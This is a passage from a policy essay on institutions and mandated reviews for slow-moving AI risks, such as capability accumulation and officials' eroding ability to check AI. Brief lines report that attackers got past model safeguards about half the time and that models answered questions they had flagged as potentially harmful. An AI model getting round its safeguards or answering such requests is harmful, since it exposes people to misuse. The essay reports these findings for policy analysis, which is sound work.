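Some of the centre's work reaches the public through a partner. In October Scale AI announced DualChem, a test of how much AI models help people with chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Experts wrote 600 questions, and Scale tried them on about 30 models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. They usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially serving a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the first subject, and that Scale's head of policy offered to build similar tests in any other field the government cared about. If officials ran such tests in the same form for years, they could track how capabilities accumulate. But the tests examine only models, so they would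 not show whether people still check what the models produce.

Wallsten argues that every institution he surveyed did what it could measure and report on, and that AI institutes emphasise testing models because testing is measurable. He calls this drift towards measurable work the subtlest way for an organisation to fail.

Writing in March 2026, Wallsten treats the British and American institutes as two examples of vulnerability to politics, but their situations have since diverged. Both changed name and purpose on a minister's decision. The British institute now has access to the prime minister and more money, while the American one has no permanent head and publishes nothing. Neither is established by statute, so this difference depends on who is in office.

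### Two international groups of scientists

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its 40 members assess existing research and produce an annual report, which governments discuss at a UN meeting. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organisations back it, and the British science department publishes it.

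Both groups can consider slow change. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covers effects on jobs and human autonomy as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Short updates come out between the main editions to keep up with the technology. In the second update, in November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that models anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. A government could follow both figures from one update to the next.

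Both groups, however, depend on research that other people choose to do. Bengio and colleagues noted that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Wallsten points out that Bengio's team could not assess whether the frameworks reduce risk, because hardly anyone has studied the question. This dependence limits the groups most on slow-moving risks. If nobody pays for a ten-year study of how caseworkers' skills change after an agency adopts AI, neither group will have findings to review.

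International reports also need someone to raise them in national politics. British parliamentarians cited the UK's Climate Change Committee far more often than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI has no equivalent national committee that could use a global finding to demand action from a particular minister.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see things that a scientific panel learns about only after publication, if at all. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described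 similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

With this access, evaluators could find a gap in a company's oversight of its own AI systems before it caused a public incident, but the company would have no legal duty to close the gap.

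A bank cannot turn its examiners away because the law gives the regulator a right of entry, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to renew the agreements. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that companies still either test their own systems or choose who tests them. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that their income would no longer depend on pleasing the companies they examine.

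The US government has since taken a partial step toward outside audits. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. The commitment is voluntary, and the companies will still choose their auditors. Auditors and evaluators inside an AI company also can't see what its customers do. They might notice that the company's engineers had stopped reading the code that AI wrote for them, but not that a benefits agency had stopped reading the decisions that AI wrote for it.

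### A commission, a regulator and independent expertise

In September 2026 Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called for a permanent federal commission to regulate AI. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), he suggests five members, including a chair, because he thinks a group deliberates better than a single head. The commission could investigate companies, require regular disclosures from them, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license AI models or be funded by the companies.

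Sunstein would like the commission to be independent, but the US Constitution probably doesn't allow this. In American law, an agency is independent if the president can dismiss its leaders only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. Sunstein explains that the Supreme Court recently rejected this protection for agencies in general, except for the central bank and possibly a few others. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could give it to an AI commission. A 2025 proposal by the campaign group ControlAI to turn the US institute into an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department faces the same constitutional problem.

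Sunstein suggests that the president could instead promise publicly not to remove commissioners without cause. He acknowledges that no court could enforce the promise. It would still make a dismissal more embarrassing, but a president who wanted to silence a commissioner might accept that.

Even if Congress could not protect the commissioners, it could protect the commission's work by passing a law that sets the date of each report and requires its publication. A newly appointed commissioner would then inherit the same duty. Sunstein's outline, which he calls preliminary, does little here for slow-moving risks. He suggests a report on AI's dangers within 90 days of the commission's creation but no regular reports after that, and trends appear only when somebody compares reports over time. He also suggests that the commission should generally weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. A rule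 that made agencies keep trained caseworkers could fare badly, since the salaries are due now and the benefit depends on a failure that may be years away.

British parliamentarians want a regulator too, and the constitution doesn't prevent Parliament from protecting one by law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026. It found existing law fragmented and noted that no regulator can test an AI system before release or block its release. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) recommends a single independent body, established by statute, that would set codes of practice, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance.

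This proposal addresses the erosion of oversight more directly than Sunstein's. The committee argues that a "human in the loop", who nominally approves an AI system's decisions, does not amount to meaningful human involvement. The regulator could therefore challenge an agency where an official signed a thousand AI decisions a day. The committee also wants the regulator to be the central place for people to raise concerns about AI, which could draw its attention away from slow-moving harms. People complain when they know something has gone wrong, so these harms prompt few complaints. Unless the law reserved some staff for the regulator's own inquiries, urgent complaints could take up most of its time.

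A British bill may not come soon. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham thought international principles should come first. He hopes to agree on them during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

European advisers have concentrated on expertise. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the EU's chief scientific advisers issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, monitor them continuously, and learn from near misses as well as failures. It also recommends stronger tests and human oversight for uses of AI that would be difficult to reverse. This last criterion suits slow-moving risks well because it can apply even when an AI system has made no serious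 mistakes. For example, an agency about to stop training caseworkers could ask how long it would take to start again. The advisers already have a continuing role and can begin work on their own initiative, but their advice does not bind the European Commission.

### A permanent endowment

All the government bodies described here depend on yearly budgets or on politicians' goodwill. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes a private research centre that would depend on neither. AI companies and foundations would give it $250 million that they could never take back. The money would support about 14 resident scholars and a visiting programme at roughly $12 million a year. To sustain that spending indefinitely, the fund would have to earn about 4.8 per cent a year above inflation.

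Donors would have no seats on the board and no veto over research. Trustees would take office at staggered times so that no single group could replace them all at once. Wallsten would also put the centre far from any capital city, to keep its scholars from becoming part of the political world they study. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, already has similar financial protection through an irrevocable $280 million trust.

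Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, one of the best-known centres in the field, in April 2024, although donors were still willing to support it. The philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from raising funds in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. Wallsten concludes that the new centre should be independent of any university. The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which studies complex systems, has operated this way since 1984, though it mostly avoids questions of policy.

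An endowment would protect the centre from a hostile minister, but Wallsten acknowledges that founders have most influence at the start, when they choose the first trustees and write the mandate. AI companies could therefore steer the centre before its independence began. He also recognises that scholars with secure funding may drift towards questions that matter little to anyone else. He wants outside reviewers to check the centre's usefulness, and he would revise or abandon the design if the centre's research had not informed any policy or corporate decision after five years. That may be too short a test for slow-moving risks, since Britain's Climate Change Committee spent more than five years recommending some measures before ministers accepted them.

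Wallsten also does not want the centre to have access to companies' models or data, partly because a centre that needed access would have to stay on good terms with the companies. Its scholars would study how companies and governments behave and assess each year whether companies' safety frameworks actually constrain them. They could notice that a company had weakened its promises a little every year, which is itself a slow-moving risk. But they would rely on others to measure capability accumulation, and ministers would not have to answer them. The centre could therefore complement a public body with legal powers but not replace one.

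The strongest objection Wallsten considers is that AI may be too varied a problem for any single institution, and that standards bodies, markets and piecemeal rules might manage it better, as they did the internet. He replies that $12 million a year is a small price for finding out. His point about cost is persuasive, but it does not show that 14 scholars would find the answer.

### Protected prevention budgets

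In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines governments that already rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He builds on the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues. In his version, each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention. The officials who remain understand less and delegate more to AI, which weakens their skills further. To break the cycle, he would give prevention bodies constitutionally protected budgets that politicians could change only by a supermajority and could not divert in an emergency.

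Sahoo supports the idea with a simulation based on this equation:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

C is an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends. D is the share of decisions it delegates to AI, and U is 1 in a year when it does not use that capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the loss from delegation, at 0.08 and α, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. An institution that delegated half its decisions and never used its capacity would lose 13 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, or about half in five years.

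In the main simulation, capacity falls below a point of no return after about 18 years. Formal ways to challenge AI decisions, combined with rules that direct attention to high-impact problems, delay that fall to about year 25. Protected budgets delay it to about year 38.

These timelines come from a simulation with assumed parameters and haven't been observed in a real government. Sahoo took the rates of loss from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and fading skills, which may not apply to officials who work with AGI. The point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years with lower rates, and after 8 to 12 years with higher ones. Changing the rates shifts the date more than the protected budgets do.

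In Sahoo's equation, an institution that keeps delegating a fixed share of its decisions loses a fixed percentage of its capacity every year, so its capacity eventually falls below any positive level. This guarantees the result Sahoo finds reassuring, that capacity crosses the threshold under every set of rates. He also reports that capacity recovers under a fuller package of reforms, although the equation has no term that would let it grow.

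His historical evidence is weak as well. By his classification, inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. He describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which cannot be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages may be shares of only the prevention and emergency programmes he compared.

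After September 2001, the US government reorganised emergency management around terrorism and neglected natural hazards, which is better evidence for the underlying worry. Protected budgets are also a binding rule, and González-Ricoy describes survey experiments in which rules of this kind made people more willing to support long-term investments.

A constitutional lock would be hard to establish, however. The United States would need a constitutional amendment, and in Britain a later Parliament could repeal the protection by a simple majority. A lock would also face the democratic objection to long-term institutions, because a minority of legislators could stop a newly elected government from changing its priorities.

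An ordinary law could protect specialists' time, which is scarcer than money. After a large cyberattack, a minister will want every available AI specialist to work on the response, regardless of how the budget is allocated. The law could reserve a fixed share of an AI institute's staff for slow-moving risks and require the minister to tell Parliament before reassigning them. Some specialists would then study benefits decisions during an emergency while their colleagues worked through the night, a drawback Sahoo openly accepts in his own scheme.

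## Do compulsory reviews on a fixed timetable work?

A law can require someone to reassess a slow-moving risk by a set date, whether or not it is in the news. Such a requirement can settle when specialists must report and to whom, which a law that only reserves specialists for these risks does not. Britain reviews its state pension age this way, and the United States reviews its air quality standards and its bridges. Since 2023, the world's governments have also had to review their joint progress on climate change. The reviews have taken place in all four cases, although some were years late, but they have led to decisions much less reliably.

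### The parts of a review

A mandated review has six parts:

- The date is the deadline for the first review and the longest permitted gap between later ones.
- The reviewer is the person or body that carries out the work, and may be independent or may be judging its own performance.
- The question defines what the reviewer has to assess.
- The evidence is the information the reviewer can obtain, including any power to demand data.
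- The audience is whoever receives the findings.
- The next step is what somebody must do afterwards, such as reply, vote or make a repair.

Many laws supply only some of these. A law that told a benefits agency to "keep its use of AI under review" would supply only a question, and the agency could comply by holding a meeting. The *International AI Safety Report* has well-qualified reviewers and a wide range of evidence, but no law fixes its date. It also makes no specific policy recommendations, as Bengio and colleagues explain, so governments have none to respond to.

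### Britain's state pension age

The Pensions Act 2014 specifies most of the six parts. Ministers must review the state pension age at least every six years and publish the outcome. They must first consider two reports. The Government Actuary writes one, on life expectancy. Someone the minister appoints writes the other, on wider factors, as Morrissey explains in *Independent Report on State Pension age*. The pension age is rising from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028. The law sets a further rise to 68 for 2044–46, and the main dispute has been whether to bring it forward.

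| Review | Independent reviewer | Advice on the rise to 68 | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2017) | John Cridland, a former head of the CBI | Bring it forward to 2037–39 | Accepted the dates, but put off legislation until after another review |
| Second (2023) | Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a former minister | Bring it forward to 2041–43 | Left the law unchanged and proposed another review after the next election |
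| Third (launched July 2025) | Suzy Morrissey of the Pensions Policy Institute | Asked for a decision framework | Outcome due by March 2029 |

Two independent reviewers advised an earlier rise, but the date in the law has not changed. Ministers have to publish an outcome, but the process does not require them to put the reviewer's proposal to a vote. The timetable may also have made delay easier, because in 2017 and 2023 ministers could point to a future review as a reason to wait.

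Waiting was not necessarily a mistake, and a review can work without leading to a change in the law. Projections of life expectancy fell between the first two reviews, which weakened the case for an earlier rise. The consumer organisation Which? also cites research by the Institute for Fiscal Studies that found income poverty among 65-year-olds rose from 10 to 24 per cent after the previous increase, from 65 to 66, took effect.

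But ministers could finish the third review by its legal deadline of March 2029 and still be too late to follow Cridland's advice. The government must give at least ten years' notice of a change, according to Which?, so a rise that begins in 2037 would need confirmation by 2027.

The third review also has a different task. Under the terms of reference, *Third Review of State Pension age*, Morrissey is to recommend a framework for ministers to use when considering future changes. A framework may be easier to accept than a date because it doesn't by itself make anyone retire later, but somebody will still have to propose the date. Osborne Clarke's *DB and DC* notes that ministers may share the findings with the Second Pensions Commission, which expects to finish in the first half of 2027. The review would then at least have a second audience with its own reasons to use it.

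Reviewers can also meet every deadline while other evidence goes out of date. In *Transition to State Pension Age* (2026), the Work and Pensions Committee criticised the government for not having updated its assessments of the impact of the rising pension age since 2011–13. Both completed reviews took place after those assessments.

### American air quality standards

Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years and revise them where appropriate. A committee of independent scientists advises on each review, and the EPA must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. If the agency misses the deadline, the Act explicitly allows anyone to sue its head to compel the review.

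The EPA has often missed its review deadline. It set a limit for lead in air in 1978 and did not change it for thirty years. An environmental group in Missouri sued in 2004, and a court ordered the agency to complete its review. In 2008 the EPA cut the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. The size of the cut suggests that a standard can fall far behind the science when nobody enforces the timetable.

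The reviews of fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, show a similar pattern. The EPA completed them in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, with gaps of nine, six and eight years. It finished the first three under court-supervised deadlines, after campaigners or state governments sued.

A judge can easily tell whether an agency has missed a deadline. Judges have less say over what the agency decides, but its duty to explain its decisions gives them some influence. In 2006 the scientific committee advised the EPA to lower its annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14. The agency kept it at 15. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the EPA had not adequately explained why that limit was safe enough, and in 2012 the agency lowered it to 12.

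Pressure to finish on time can also weaken the evidence a review relies on. In 2018 the EPA's leaders wanted the reviews of fine particles and ozone finished by the end of 2020. They dismissed the specialist panel that had been helping the committee with fine particles and decided not to appoint one for ozone. Both reviews ended in December 2020 with no change to the limits, and the ozone review was almost on schedule. The dismissed specialists had met on their own and concluded that the particle limit did not protect public health. Under the next president the EPA reopened the particle decision, and in 2024 it lowered the annual limit to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. The change of administration contributed to the reversal, so the reversal does not prove that the panel would have changed the outcome in 2020. But a legislature that enforces only the deadline may get a less thorough review.

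A right to sue is effective only if somebody wants to use it. The American Lung Association could bring cases on behalf of people with asthma, who knew that dirty air harmed them. Few people harmed by an automated benefits agency would know to sue, so a law creating a similar right would probably need to name a body to hold it, such as an auditor or a trade union.

### American bridge inspections

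On 15 December 1967 the Silver Bridge, between West Virginia and Ohio, collapsed and killed 46 people. Congress ordered national inspection standards the following year, and from 1971 states had to inspect most highway bridges at least every two years, a routine that no longer needed public attention to continue.

Regular inspections did not prevent the collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis on 1 August 2007, which killed 13 people and injured 145. Minnesota had inspected the bridge every year since 1993, twice as often as federal rules required. Inspectors score the main parts of a bridge from 0 to 9, and they had rated this bridge's superstructure 4, or "poor", since 1991. Traffic continued to cross the bridge for those sixteen years, although the state knew it was in poor condition.

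The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the problems behind the poor rating, such as corrosion and fatigue cracks, did not cause the collapse. The bridge failed because its designers in the 1960s had made some of the steel plates that joined its beams about half as thick as they should have been. Later renovations had added weight to the deck, and on the day of the collapse contractors had stacked heavy materials on it. Photographs from 2003 showed that some of the plates had bent, but inspectors were looking for deterioration since the last visit, and engineers did not include the plates when they calculated how much load the bridge could carry.

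The inspections therefore failed mainly because inspectors asked whether the bridge had got worse, and nobody asked whether it had ever been strong enough for the load it now carried. A review could miss the erosion of oversight in the same way. A reviewer who asks each year whether a benefits agency's AI system still performs as well as last year may never ask whether the remaining staff could detect a serious fault.

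The Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh is a clearer example of reviews that weren't followed by action. It fell in January 2022, injuring several people, after about a decade of poor ratings. Inspectors had identified the corrosion and blocked drains that led to the collapse, and had repeatedly recommended repairs. The Safety Board blamed the city's failure to act on those recommendations.

These two collapses do not show that the inspection programme is useless. Inspectors rated roughly a fifth of American highway bridges structurally deficient in 1992, and about 7 per cent were in poor condition in 2023. The government changed the definition in between, and nobody can know what would have happened without inspections. But from 1978 Congress used inspection scores to decide which bridges could receive federal money for repair or replacement, so states had a financial reason to care about a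 bad score even if no newspaper reported it.

### The global stocktake

The Paris Agreement of 2015 links each review to a later decision. Every five years, starting in 2023, governments review their collective progress on climate change. Two years after each review, they must submit new national pledges, which the findings are supposed to inform.

The first stocktake finished on time, in December 2023, at a UN conference in Dubai. Its fixed date put a difficult subject at the top of the agenda without a disaster to prompt it. Drawing on almost two years of technical work, governments called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They also recognised that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions to about 60 per cent below their 2019 level by 2035.

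Only 13 of the agreement's 195 parties submitted their new pledges by the deadline of 10 February 2025, though many others did so later that year. In November 2025 the UN's climate office estimated that the pledges submitted by then would cut emissions by about 12 per cent from 2019 to 2035.

The stocktake is weak at turning review into action. By design, it assesses the world's progress as a whole and does not judge individual countries, so each government can agree that the total is inadequate and still maintain that its own contribution is fair. Nobody can penalise a government for a late or weak pledge. These limits were partly a concession to get nearly every country to take part, since governments might never have accepted a stricter review. A national review of AI could avoid the problem by naming each department that had lost the ability to check its systems, instead of reporting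 an average for the whole government.

### Review duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act contains the most detailed review timetable of the three AI laws compared here. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its obligations, but the amending law, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), goes straight from Article 111 to Article 113 and leaves the review duties unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the resulting text. The European Commission must:

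- assess once a year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses of AI;
- report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision could be more effective;
- evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether its own AI Office has enough powers;
- publish a report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that;
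- assess enforcement by 2 August 2031.

The postponement has made the first of the larger reviews less useful. The rules for most high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, so the Commission will have at most eight months of experience with them when it reports in August 2028. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, the rules start on the day the report is due.

The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so the Act covers the benefits agency described earlier. But if an agency's system was in use before the rules apply, the agency has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design is significantly changed. The Commission will write its 2028 and 2029 reports before then, so the 2031 assessment would be the first of these larger reviews to consider how well such agencies are meeting their duties.

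The European Commission completed its first yearly assessment on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act came into force. It consulted member states and other interested groups and analysed databases of AI incidents, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most member states that discussed the list of prohibited practices saw no need to change it, and many said the same of the high-risk list. They pointed out that enforcement had not begun, so there was little experience to assess. One country suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malicious software. The Commission thought existing laws probably covered the danger but marked the idea for further monitoring.

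Member states had good reasons to think it was too early for changes, but the method would be a poor way to find slow-moving risks at any time. An incident database contains events that somebody noticed and reported. The Commission also can't add a use to the high-risk list without showing that its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed, which is difficult when the evidence consists of many small changes. The Commission must also judge its own AI Office, whereas the Pensions Act requires an outside reviewer.

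The reviews due in 2028 must examine the money, technical resources and staff of the national authorities that enforce the Act. If the Commission used the same measures in each review, it could detect a gradual loss of capacity among regulators. The Commission has no similar duty to examine whether the organisations that use AI still have people who can check it.

It is also unclear who would enforce the timetable. Member states and EU institutions can take the Commission to court for failing to act. Sweden did so successfully after the Commission missed a 2013 deadline on hormone-disrupting chemicals. A missed deadline in August 2028 would be easy to prove, but the yearly requirement is vaguer because the Act does not specify the day each assessment is due.

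### California and New York

The two main American state laws focus on the companies that develop the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

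New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer needs the agreement of a new state office to use a different schedule for its summaries.

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". This definition covers capability accumulation to the extent that it makes such an incident more likely, but excludes harm that builds up through thousands of separate decisions, even if the total harm is larger. A company could therefore review its framework faithfully every year without having to consider how its product affects the skills of the officials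 who use it.

The states' own reviews have a wider scope. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The law currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but as training becomes more efficient, a model below that threshold may be as capable as an older one above it. The yearly review gives officials a chance to notice this, though the legislature does not have to respond.

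From 2028, New York's office must report each year on incidents, relevant developments and any changes it recommends to the law. The report goes to the governor and to the leaders of both parties in each house of the legislature. Including both parties is sensible, because opposition politicians accounted for much of the use of the Climate Change Committee's work in Britain.

| Review | First due | Capability accumulation | Erosion of oversight |
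|---|---|---|---|
| EU: yearly check of two lists | Done in May 2026 | Only if it creates a new high-risk or prohibited use | Only through the uses listed |
| EU: four-yearly report on areas and supervision | August 2028 | Indirectly | Yes, among regulators |
| EU: four-yearly report on the whole Act | August 2029 | Possible | Possible |
| California: companies' yearly framework reviews | Within a year of each framework | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophic incident | Only inside the company |
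| California: yearly review of definitions | January 2027 | Yes, in part | No |
| New York: yearly state report | From January 2028 | Possible | Possible, if the office considers it relevant |

None of these laws expressly requires a review of whether people outside AI companies and regulators can still do without the AI systems they use. For the laws marked "possible" in the table, whether a review covers this depends on the interests of whoever writes the report. A legislature could fix this with little extra work by adding one question to an existing review, such as how many staff in each public body can still make its decisions without AI.

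### How long should the gap be?

A suitable interval depends on how fast the thing under review changes. If a measure doubles every d months, then between two reviews T months apart it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

According to the evaluator METR, the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The table applies the formula with d = 3.6.

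| Gap between reviews | Growth in the measure | A review with this interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | Companies' risk summaries in California and New York |
| 6 months | About 3-fold | None of those described here |
| 1 year | About 10-fold | EU check of two lists; California's definitions |
| 2 years | About 100-fold | US bridge inspections |
| 4 years | About 10,000-fold | EU report on the whole AI Act |
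| 5 years | About 100,000-fold | US air quality standards; global stocktake |
| 6 years | About 1,000,000-fold | UK state pension age |

These figures extend a recent trend and are not forecasts. Growth may slow, and small errors in d have large effects over long periods. If the measure doubled every 12 months, it would grow 32-fold in five years instead of 100,000-fold. The measure would also stop making sense after 100,000-fold growth, because a model that began with 20-hour tasks would be completing tasks that take one person about a thousand years, and nobody could build a test from those. A model with a time horizon ten times longer is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Still, the table shows that review intervals borrowed from pensions or air quality would be far too long for AI capabilities, even if progress slowed considerably.

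The formula can also be rearranged to set the gap between reviews. To limit growth between reviews to a factor of F, the gap should be no longer than d × log₂F. Officials willing to accept a fourfold increase would need a review about every seven months.

Fixed timetables would also have to allow for the time a review takes. The Commission consulted member states on the two lists in May and June 2025 and reported in May 2026. A measure that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about tenfold between the consultation and the report. Shortening reviews may therefore help as much as holding them more often.

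The erosion of oversight probably needs a different timetable. Sahoo assumes a slower process, in which an agency loses 13 per cent of its remaining capacity each year. At that rate, a yearly review would find the first loss while the agency still had most of its experienced staff, but after six years more than half its capacity would be gone. Reviewing the agency every three months would add little, because few caseworkers lose their skills that quickly.

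### Fixed dates or events?

A legislature could instead tie reviews to events. California's and New York's laws already do this in part. A company must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. When reviews are tied to releases, they become more frequent as companies release models more often, so the legislature does not have to guess the right interval.

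But reviews triggered by events will miss changes that happen without one. For example, a benefits agency's last experienced caseworker could retire without any model release to prompt a review. Reviews tied to releases also encourage officials to compare each model with the one before, so a regulator could approve eight small increases that add up to a doubling. And whoever decides what counts as an event has some control over whether the review happens. Under both state laws, developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to require a new report.

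Combining a fixed timetable with reviews triggered by events would cover more cases. New York already does this for a minor purpose, requiring large developers to file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and to renew it every two years, or earlier if the ownership or other important information changes. A law could require reviews of the risks themselves in the same way, at least every year and sooner after a serious incident or a large jump in capability. Similarly, US rules have since 2022 required inspections at least every 12 months for bridges in serious condition, and allowed longer gaps than the usual two years for some bridges in good condition.

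The fixed date should remain as the latest date for the next review. Otherwise, a long period without incidents would also pass without reviews, and a slow-moving risk could grow unobserved.

### When reports go unread

One objection to frequent reviews is that they turn into paperwork. Officials copy last year's text, legislators stop opening the document, and everyone can say that the matter is under review. Congress accepted part of this criticism in 1995, when it passed a law to end many of the regular reports that agencies had to send it. The yearly terrorism assessments of the 1990s were accurate and reached their readers, but the intelligence agencies changed little. After sixteen years, a "poor" rating for the I-35W bridge had come to seem normal.

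The new state laws are open to the same objection. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the safety incident reports it receives. It must also provide a way for companies to submit quarterly risk summaries, which it must keep confidential, but the law does not expressly require anyone to review them. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the state's yearly report only has to cover incidents. A company could describe a steadily growing risk in four summaries a year without any legislator hearing of it. New York's law has much the same gap, although its office can include anything it considers relevant in its yearly report.

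The objection is a good reason to separate the people who need frequent information from those who make decisions. Technical staff could check a few fixed measures every three months and publish the results on a page or two. Legislators would get a full report once a year, which should compare the latest figures with those from the previous year and from several years earlier.

A repeated warning should also require a stronger response than a first one. At Fern Hollow, inspectors could recommend the same repairs year after year without forcing anyone to choose between making them and closing the bridge. A law on AI oversight could let an agency's managers answer a finding the first time, require the minister to reply publicly if the reviewer repeated it a year later, and require the minister to appear before a legislative committee if it recurred in the third year. This could work even if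 most reports were dull and little read, because an unresolved problem would escalate each year.

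## Do sunset clauses force a second look?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, whereas they can ignore a review and the law stays unchanged. Supporters expect the deadline to make politicians return to a subject they would otherwise forget. American legislatures have set such deadlines in areas as different as state licensing boards and foreign surveillance, and the results depend heavily on what would expire and who would object to losing it.

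### Who has to act

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that permanent and temporary laws differ only in what happens by default. Opponents of a permanent federal law in the United States need a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature to end it. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters need the same approval again to keep it. The First Congress debated this point when it considered a law on import duties. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an expiry date won.

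Suppose a law comes up for renewal four times, and each time there is an 80% chance that a majority is willing and able to renew it. If the votes are independent, the law has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving all four, so it would more likely than not lapse even though it usually has majority support.

A permanent law does better because a legislature is often unable to do anything at all. Let a be the probability that supporters can pass a bill at any one decision and b the probability that opponents can. In the remaining cases neither side can, because the legislature is split, busy or uninterested. Over n decisions, the chances of survival are:

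Permanent law: (1 − b)ⁿ

Temporary law: aⁿ

Suppose that at each decision supporters have an 80 per cent chance of being able to pass a bill (a = 0.8) and opponents have a 5 per cent chance (b = 0.05). The permanent law then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving four decisions, against 41 per cent for the temporary one. The difference comes entirely from the 15 per cent of occasions when neither side can pass a bill, because the permanent law then stays in force and the temporary one lapses. If interest fades until supporters can pass a bill only half the time, the temporary law's chance drops to about 6 per cent, while the permanent law's stays at 81 per cent.

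The same majority often lasts for years, so real votes are not independent, and the temporary law's true chance in the first case is probably between 41 and 80 per cent. Shorter terms also lower the chance. A law with five-year terms needs four renewals to reach its twenty-fifth year. With two-year terms it would need twelve, and its chance of getting that far would be about 7 per cent.

A safeguard with an expiry date is most likely to lapse when few people are paying attention, which is usually the case with a slow-moving risk. If the temporary provision is instead a delay, an exemption or an emergency power, an inattentive legislature lets it lapse and the ordinary rule returns. For example, suppose a law requires a benefits agency to keep enough caseworkers to check its AI system. If that duty expires after five years, its supporters must win a vote to keep it, but if the duty is permanent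 and the agency has a five-year exemption, the agency must win a vote to extend the exemption.

A temporary safeguard can end without its opponents having to pass anything. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse in 2004.

Exemptions have proved harder to end than the arithmetic suggests, because the people who benefit from them keep track of the expiry date. Since the late 1970s Congress has periodically renewed a package of temporary tax provisions known as the "extenders". If organised lobbying raises the chance of each renewal from 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of surviving four renewals doubles from about 41 to 81 per cent. Gersen adds that legislators may benefit too, since each deadline gives them another chance to extract favours from the groups that need a renewal.

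### Reconsideration and routine extension

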